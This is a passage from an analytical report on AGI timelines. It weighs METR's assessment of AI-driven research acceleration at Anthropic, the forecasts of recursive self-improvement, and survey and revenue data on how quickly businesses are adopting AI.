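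METR has also had people, rather than programs, judge an agent's code. In 2025 it gave 18 tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the automatic tests on about 38% of them, but none of it was good enough to add to the projects without changes. Problems included missing documentation and poor code quality, which the tests didn't check. In November 2026, OpenAI's researchers were still complaining about the code quality of much stronger models.

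The evidence on messy tasks supports the forecasters more. When METR first published its time horizons, in 2025, it rated its longer tasks for features of real work, such as unclear goals and changing conditions. Models succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but they improved on them at about the same rate as on the tidy ones. If that still holds, tests overstate how well models do real work but show roughly how fast they are improving at it. But even METR's messier tasks were tidier than most jobs, since a program could still mark them. Naam credits METR with continuing to work on the problem, and METR's November tests use much longer tasks drawn from AI research.

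A tidy test resembles real work least when the work is open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

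Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. The models also date from before the autumn. But the result fits what OpenAI's staff say about agents, which can build and run an experiment more easily than they can tell whether it was worth running. A company using such agents may need fewer engineers, but it still needs people who can tell when a finished piece of research isn't good enough.

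## AI that speeds up AI research

Agents don't have to replace researchers to bring AGI closer. An assistant that fails at half its tasks can still help a company finish its next model sooner, and that model may be a better assistant. The shortest forecasts now depend on this loop. The argument behind them runs roughly as follows:

1. AI already speeds up AI research a good deal.
2. The speed-up compounds, because faster research produces better models, which speed up research further.
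3. No shortage of computing, data or ideas stops this before AI can do the research by itself.
4. Automated research then soon fills the remaining gaps in what AI can do.
5. So AGI is likely, or has a substantial chance, by the end of 2028.

This is the strongest argument for short timelines. It only needs AI to be good at one kind of work at first, so an AI running a shop badly doesn't count against it. It also explains why AI might improve faster than past trends suggest. But the later premises on the list have less evidence behind them.

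### When gains compound

Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement usually takes more work than the last. AI that helps with research will therefore lead to recursive self-improvement, with gains that compound, only if each gain raises research output by more than the difficulty of the next one rises.

Suppose a new model lets a company's researchers get 20% more done each month, and the next improvement of the same size takes 15% more work. The company will then need about 4% less time for it than for the last one. If it takes 25% more work instead, the company will need about 4% more time, though AI is helping just as much. If each improvement multiplies research output by *a* and the work needed for the next one by *d*, then the time for the *n*th improvement after the first is:

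time = (time for the first) × (d ÷ a)^n

Progress accelerates if *a* is larger than *d*. Here is what happens if the first improvement takes six months:

| Output rises each time by | Difficulty rises each time by | Time for the tenth improvement after the first | Time for an endless series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 9 months | No limit |
| 20% | 15% | 4 months | 12 years |
| 50% | 15% | 13 days | 26 months |

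Improvements can't continue forever, because something would run out first. But the table shows that the pace depends heavily on how far *a* exceeds *d*. In the middle row the gains compound, yet the company's first four improvements take about 23 months, compared with 24 months without any acceleration. Someone watching until the end of 2028 would barely notice the acceleration. A short-timeline claim that relies on compounding requires something closer to the bottom row.

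Nobody has measured *a* or *d* directly. Cotra explains that before AI helped much, ideas were getting harder to find, and companies kept their pace roughly steady by hiring more people and buying more computing. So one sign of AI's contribution would be a company that improves its models faster than before without a matching rise in staff or computing.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In November METR, an outside nonprofit, reported signs that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, headcounts, counts of code and spending on agents. They also held about fifteen interviews with key staff. According to Brinsa's *Twice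 as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

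The confidence interval makes the 1.9 look more certain than it is. As Brinsa points out, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers rather than only Anthropic's.

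The result also depends on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had itself published an acceleration of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos models and then continued at the old rate.

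There was certainly a jump. Todd reports that on Anthropic's index, Mythos looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Mythos was a new family of models above Opus, previously the company's largest, and a company can add a larger family only occasionally. METR thinks the newest unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. That seems a fair reading of a small number of points, and it still includes most of the acceleration.

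METR lists other ways it could be wrong. The AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index sometimes understates how much a model's real-world effects have grown.

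### Most of the evidence is missing

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, but not what the material was. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. It says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

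Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". Anthropic's analysis can add detail, but it won't be an independent check on METR's report.

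METR is reasonably independent, though not completely. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. But AI companies give it free access to their models, and it needs their goodwill to get inside access again, which gives it a reason to be gentle with Anthropic.

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, it concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that its staff survey provided little evidence. Anthropic's public risk report of August put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a confidential version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the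 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These criticisms make it hard to believe that METR wrote what its host, Anthropic, wanted. Both had some reason to find the acceleration impressive, though, and that worry is harder to dismiss. Anthropic was about to sell shares in a company whose plan is AI that improves AI, and METR exists because its staff take the dangers of AI seriously. But thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and people are less likely to persuade themselves of a result that surprises them.

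### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI assistants. METR is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing used to train models. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

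A pace of 1.9 is the old pace plus an extra 0.9. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra, the pace due to AI is:

1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project arrive at the same rounded figure of 1.7, and their new forecasts depend heavily on it. It is the product of an uncertain measurement and a subjective guess, and other defensible inputs change it a good deal:

| Total acceleration | Pace due to AI if its share is 80% | Pace due to AI if its share is 50% |
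|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.63 (after a one-off jump) | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 (METR's high case) | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Every entry is above one, as we would expect given how much money companies spend on these agents. So the first premise looks true. It is still unclear whether AI has sped up progress by a quarter or more than doubled its pace, and the forecasts depend on a figure towards the upper end.

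### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff give much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought.

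The polls are consistent with a company-wide speedup of 1.7 times. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 45 go on writing code and other work that agents speed up twelvefold, and 55 go on meetings, deciding what to try and waiting for training runs. The 45 days shrink to 3.75 and the 55 don't change, so the project takes 58.75 days. Every researcher on it can truthfully report a twelvefold gain on the work she does with AI, though the whole project goes only 1.7 times as fast.

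If this picture is right, the speedup from AI is already close to its limit. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the 55 days untouched, so the project could go at most about 1.8 times as fast. To speed it up further, agents would have to take over some of the work done in those days. If they sped up 80 of the 100 days twelvefold, the project would go 3.75 times as fast.

Cotra's reading of the twelvefold figure has no such ceiling. She works backwards from a doubling in the pace of overall progress, which comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute supplied half of the old pace and hasn't sped up, algorithms must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If compute supplied a third, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

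Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which output is the square root of the product of labour and computing. With the same computing, a company then needs nine times the labour to triple its output and four times to double it. Because faster progress has also been using up the easy ideas for several months, she thinks labour today would have to increase about tenfold. She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside.

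Her result is close to what the staff report, which surprises her, but her inputs allow anything from four to well over ten, so the match is less impressive than it looks. With 1.7 instead of 2, the starting requirement is roughly four to six. In her formula, a hundredfold gain in labour would still make algorithms improve ten times as fast, because researchers with more time can get more out of each experiment. By contrast, the same gain would add almost nothing in the 100-day project.

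Real research is probably somewhere in between. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more of them. So faster coding changes which experiments happen, as Cotra's formula requires. But the extra experiments still need computing power, and many will yield nothing.

Other estimates of the gain are lower than those in the polls. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that eight times the code would mean researchers' effective output had more than doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey that METR (2026) published in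 May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but put the gain in the value of the work at between 1.4 and 2 times, apparently because much of the work that AI sped up was of little value.

A stricter measure of AI's speedup is how much faster a company's staff would have to work, at everything, for the company to accept losing AI in exchange. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used this measure earlier in the year and called a fourfold speedup very unlikely. It added that accepting that figure would radically shorten its timelines. Cotra's estimate on much the same measure is tenfold, so a reader who accepts METR's report and her formula should shorten their timelines a lot. The formula is the weakest part of this argument, because nobody has tested it on anything like the present situation.

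### What the AI Futures Project changed

METR's report changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence had. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November all its forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as *AI 2027* had projected it would five months later.

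They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
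| Use a simple model of runaway software progress by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| The same, keeping only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |

The group's model rates AI's research taste relative to that of human researchers. If recent progress continues in a straight line, AI's taste will surpass that of the best humans in the second half of 2027. This projection assumes that taste improves in step with the abilities that benchmarks measure. It doesn't assume that AI speeds up research any further, so doubts about compounding aren't a reason to dismiss it.

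The staff's productivity reports give the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think the exponential curve they used may be too conservative, but that the reports may be too optimistic. For the automation levels, they relied on a graph in which Anthropic classified its research tasks by how much of the work AI did. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extended the same data and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. Forecasts that extend the same graph, as these two do, tend to be similar.

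The two dates for the speed-up per index point depend on how much AI was helping a year ago. If the staff's account of their past productivity is accurate, AI was already helping then, and the method gives December 2027. If AI wasn't doing any meaningful automation then, the whole speed-up happened in twelve months, so growth was steeper and the method gives July.

Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if software progress can keep accelerating without more computing power. The model assumes the strong compounding in the bottom row of the earlier table, so it is not evidence that such compounding will happen.

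The full model is the most elaborate and gives the earliest date. Its makers ran it with many combinations of assumptions and threw away the runs that didn't match METR's findings. In most of the remaining runs, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's researchers complained about in November, that their agents lacked taste, though Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. Also requiring the runs to match the slower pace of May 2026 pushes the date back, because it rules out many of the fastest ones.

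Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate treats that estimate as true. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Suppose the chance was 4%, and that METR would have estimated about 1.7 half the time if the true figure was at least 1.7 and a tenth of the time if it was lower. The probability that the true figure is 1.7 or more is then 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.096), or about 17%. The half and the tenth are invented, and the forecasters had good reasons to doubt their model, since there was other evidence against it by then. But when a measurement gives a result that forecasters thought very unlikely, they should doubt the measurement as well as the model.

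The methods also share a source of evidence. The polls, the automation graph and the data behind METR's estimate all come from Anthropic. A mistake about Anthropic would move nearly all of the seven dates, so their clustering between early 2027 and mid-2028 is less of a consensus than it looks.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra says her date for superintelligence, within a year if the acceleration compounds, is a naive extrapolation. Dates like this rest on simple arithmetic. Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in twelve. If its pace doubles again after each further year's worth of progress at the old rate, the next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole series ends within twelve months.

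If the pace doubles only after every two years' worth of old-pace progress, the series takes 24 months, just inside this report's window. If the pace stays at 1.9 times the old one, Anthropic still makes about four years' worth of old-pace progress by the end of 2028. That may well be enough for a superhuman AI researcher, and it is enough according to the straight-line forecast from research taste. So compounding isn't strictly necessary for the nearer milestone. It matters far more for AGI in the full sense, since four years of progress at the old pace would leave a lot of ordinary work that AI still couldn't do.

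The best argument against Cotra's extrapolation comes from her own reasoning. Faster progress uses up ideas faster, so the gain from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace at twice the old rate. If models stopped getting better at research for a while, progress would slip back towards the old rate. Whether the pace rises or falls from here depends on *a* and *d*, and one year of doubled pace at one company is compatible with either outcome.

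### Has Anthropic only caught up?

The best alternative explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. It points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that to AI doing the research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. That change was about the same size and seems to have been followed by steady growth at the new rate, as OpenAI's was.

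On this account, each company sped up once, when it learned to train reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic sped up later than OpenAI, then passed it because Anthropic had already been improving a little faster. This would mean that the leading edge of AI sped up only once, and that coding agents aren't needed to explain its progress.

METR accepts that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI has since become the main cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a big breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think they can account for how long it has lasted. OpenAI's earlier speed-up weakens this argument, since it also lasted well over a year without much help from agents. The evidence that might settle the question has been redacted. METR saw detailed data on how reinforcement learning had progressed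 at Anthropic and still settled on 80%. That judgment deserves some weight, but less than a result other people could check.

A comparison of companies also supports nostalgebraist's view. dprkay puts Anthropic's recent trend on the AECI at about 29 points a year. OpenAI's own index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year, and the best models on Epoch AI's index have gained about 14. The three indices use different tests, so their points may not be exactly comparable. But OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, and if agents nearly double the pace of progress, one would expect OpenAI to exceed the old trend by more than a sixth.

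Anthropic may have better agents or make better use of them. Its models led on software engineering and freelance work in the autumn. Or OpenAI's gains may be more recent, since a change in the last few months would only slightly affect the annual rate in its index. If neither is true, AI is speeding up AI research only a little at OpenAI, and something specific to Anthropic explains much of the difference. OpenAI's chief scientist attributed only the smaller part of his company's recent progress in pretraining to automation.

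Imas and Garicano offer a more ordinary explanation for the industry as a whole. They find that spending and other inputs account for much of the recent acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't refute them, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Agents cost money too. If a company doubles its progress by tripling its bill for agents, AI has sped up research, but the company can do so again only if it can afford the next bill.

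The two findings are compatible if inputs explain the industry's acceleration since 2024 and AI explains additional acceleration at Anthropic since late 2025. I don't think confidence is warranted either way.

A clearer test will come in 2027. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should level off or fall back once it has used up the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning, whereas compounding gains should keep its pace rising.

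### What could hold it back

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, computing for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It says that its understanding changed several times as it got more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't tell which limits came closest to preventing progress.

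The twelve months after the report end in November 2027, before the last year of the window begins. Even a sound finding would therefore support the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 better than a forecast of AGI in 2028. Bottlenecks also tend to appear as other work gets faster. In the 100-day project, waiting and deciding take up 55% of the time without agents and about 94% with them. Their share rises only because everything else has sped up.

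People still do the most important work in AI research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. By McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A company can make a lot of progress with AI assistants, but the forecasts for 2027 will come true only if the remaining human share of the work shrinks almost to nothing within a year or so.

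### From automated research to everything else

If all of that happens and Anthropic has a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, the AI Futures Project expects AI that can do all white-collar work to follow quickly, perhaps before 2028. It reasons that a company could put thousands of tireless AI researchers to work on whatever its models still do badly. They could build practice environments for law or architecture, or discover how to make a model learn on the job, which would close many gaps at once.

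This is plausible for work that a computer can simulate or check, but much less so where the feedback comes from the real world. Suppose it takes eight attempts to train a model that can manage a shop, and each attempt needs three months of real trading and depends on the results of the last. That takes two years, however fast the researchers think, so the model is ready in September 2029. Better researchers might need three attempts instead of eight, or learn enough from old business records to skip most of the trading. Nobody knows how much time that could save, because no company has yet had such researchers.

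METR's evidence has little bearing on this step because it covers well-specified tasks inside one AI company. A reader could accept the 1.9, the 80% and even the forecast of automated research in 2027, and still give AGI by the end of 2028 a much lower probability. But even a modest chance of automated research in 2027, multiplied by a modest chance that it then solves learning on the job within a year, gives a probability too large to ignore.

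## How fast organisations and societies adopt new technology

A developer that had automated its own research would still be selling to customers who change slowly. In early October 2026, 24.6% of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. ChatGPT was nearly four years old by then. Doubters often cite figures like this, but they draw three different conclusions from them:

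- AI can't yet do what its developers claim, because otherwise firms would be using it far more.
- AGI will take many years to change the economy once it exists.
- AGI itself will arrive later, because developers need customers' money and the lessons that come from real use.

Slow economic effects don't rule out AGI by the end of 2028. Weak models, or developers running short of money and experience, would be evidence against it.

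### From an invention to a changed workplace

The best-known account of slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to have large effects. They distinguish four things that people tend to lump together. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as an agent that writes code. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of use through society, which may require firms, habits and laws to change.

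Narayanan took this further in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine learning conference. He now calls the slowest stage "adaptation". He says it takes decades and hasn't really started even in programming, where people adopted agents early. For example, he imagines firms having software made for each team instead of all buying the same product. That would change the role of software companies and might make some of them unnecessary.

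Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument isn't about when anyone will invent AGI, although people sometimes quote them against short timelines. They write that it is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Narayanan even agrees in one sense with people who say AGI is already here, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better. He separately doubts whether automated research would produce humanlike AI, mainly because nobody knows how to test for creativity, which makes it hard to train a model to have it. He also says his framework applies "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

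### Forty years with the dynamo

Their main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) used electricity to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Electrification did little for manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, when the motors' share of that power had just passed half.

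In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Many owners who first tried electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. They also had to train and hire people differently, and many factories needed a lot of trial and error to learn how.

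This history is good evidence that a technology's effects can arrive decades after the technology itself. Dynamos worked in 1900 but had changed little by then, so a technology that has had little effect isn't necessarily weak. Reorganisation doesn't explain the whole forty-year delay, though, since electricity was expensive at first and motors improved a good deal. David also found that industries already building new plants tended to electrify first. A new firm could likewise organise itself around AI from the start because it has no old procedures to dismantle, which is one reason AI might spread faster than electricity did.

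The technology analyst Azeem Azhar applies the same history to AI in *The business of AI* (Faster, Please!). He compares today's office AI assistants to light bulbs in a workshop, which were easy to install, and says AI's equivalent of the moving assembly line will take far more work and expertise.

### Why the figures may get worse first

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how a valuable technology can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose an insurer has 100 employees handling claims, each producing $100,000 of output a year. When it brings in AI, ten of them stop handling claims to clean up records, rewrite procedures and train the rest. Output falls from $10 million to $9 million with the same number of staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten have built something useful, but the accounts don't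 show it as an asset. Two years later, all 100 are handling claims again and produce $11.5 million a year, 15% more than at the start. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

The economists estimated that counting this hidden investment in computer hardware and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official figure. Large firms have to make similar investments to use AI, and *AI anxiety*, from Faster, Please!, lists data infrastructure, redesigned processes, compliance and retraining among them.

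The J-curve is a convenient explanation for anyone selling AI, because a technology that will never pay off also starts with costs and no gains. An investor can't tell from a dip today whether the technology she has bought will eventually pay off.

### Mistakes, blame and checking

Firms also move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in testing, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly repeating doctors' own diagnoses. A hospital that remembers this will test the next tool for longer, because the hospital and its doctors have to answer for any harm. Often a regulator must approve the tool as well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay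 slow wherever the consequences are this serious.

Yet health care businesses in the Census Bureau's survey are slightly more likely to use AI than other businesses. Kent Applied reports that 27.6% of them used it in early October, up from 18.1% the previous November. The survey counts a clinic that uses AI to write letters the same as one that uses it to diagnose, so the two findings don't really conflict. They show that a regulated industry can adopt AI quickly for work its regulators don't much care about.

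Someone also has to check what AI produces. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the firm can take responsibility for. He thinks AI has sped up only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

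Those numbers are consistent. If a project takes 90 days, 30 of them for coding, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the project takes about 71 days. The team can then finish 27% more projects a year. The close match is partly luck, because 2.8 times as fast is a 180% increase, the top of the range. The calculation doesn't explain the missing downloads, since faster delivery doesn't create demand for the software.

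Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. In Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), 80% of the professionals surveyed about their work on websites and apps said they now spend more time on review. Fullstory sells software to people in these jobs, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but OpenAI's researchers have the same complaint about their agents.

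### What firms report

The Census Bureau runs the best regular survey of American firms. It surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, about 200,000 every two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about AI use in "any of its business functions" (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026, though much of that increase presumably came from the new wording.

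Measured by the new question alone, growth has been steady. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that use had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Kent Applied's longer series rises from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October, or about 0.7 percentage points a month. The next readings may be harder to interpret, because an executive order changed the government's term for AI, and since 19 October the Bureau has had to ask businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI".

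Businesses have also predicted their own AI use fairly well. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper which found that in late 2025 over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% were using it. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share expecting to use AI within six months was between 20% and 23% from December to early May. October's 24.6% was only slightly above that range.

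Other surveys find far more use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for small businesses, and The Tribune reported the results in *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Fullstory reports the main findings of a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

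| Survey | Who answered | Firms using AI | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | Sample of all US employers | 24.6% | Not part of the regular question |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives | 69% | Nine in ten report no effect on jobs or productivity over three years |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 former trainees | 86% | 84% of users report no change in workforce |
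| McKinsey, 2026 | Mixed, including many large firms | Nearly nine in ten | 37% report some gain in operating profit |

Much of the difference comes from whom the surveys count. The Census Bureau counts each business once, whether it is a bakery with three employees or a bank with 50,000. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and those firms employed 32% of workers. By October the share among firms with at least 250 employees had reached 40.7%, averaged over six surveys. Goldman Sachs's former trainees had chosen to take a business course, so they are probably keener than most owners to try something new.

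The surveys all found that use is shallow. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 15% of Goldman Sachs's respondents had fully integrated it into their main operations. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. The share of McKinsey's respondents reporting a gain in profit was 37%, no higher than the year before, and such reports can't show that AI caused the gain.

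### Jobs

In the Census working paper, about two-thirds of firms using AI mainly used it to help with existing tasks, and only 2% reported job cuts because of it, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%.

National averages can hide losses among people who haven't started a career yet, and counts of redundancies leave out graduates who were never hired. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's research on young workers, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap, because firms that hired heavily after the pandemic had other reasons to stop later. But the gap fits PYMNTS's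 *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), which found small firms about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off.

The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect more to happen soon. On average, they forecast that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These changes would be noticeable but far smaller than one would expect if machines could do nearly all desk work. The executives either doubt that AGI will arrive by 2029 or haven't thought about it, and few of them are in a position to know whether it will.

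### A billion users and $27 billion a quarter

User numbers and revenue look very different from the surveys. OpenAI told investors in November that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion people a week. These are the company's own unaudited numbers, and somebody who asks for one recipe counts as a weekly user, so they are a very poor measure of how much work has changed.

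Revenue is more convincing because people don't usually keep paying for something useless. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its sales for all of 2025 were $4.59 billion, according to *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (Mint, 2026). The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900, according to *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026). These figures come from Anthropic's registration statement, where interim quarterly results generally don't need an audit.

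OpenAI's figures come from investor briefings and unnamed people, so they deserve more caution. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the two companies have calculated revenue differently, so their combined total of $27 billion for the quarter is approximate. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, says that the figure for OpenAI's annual sales rate came down from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. A forecaster who extended OpenAI's revenue trend from the old figure would have started about 40% too high.

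AI companies' revenue can grow quickly while the share of firms using AI grows slowly. A bank that raises its AI spending from $10,000 to $10 million was already a user, so it doesn't increase the share of firms that the Census Bureau counts as users. About 250 customers each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the year. A few workplaces, many of them full of programmers, use AI heavily, while the rest use it little.

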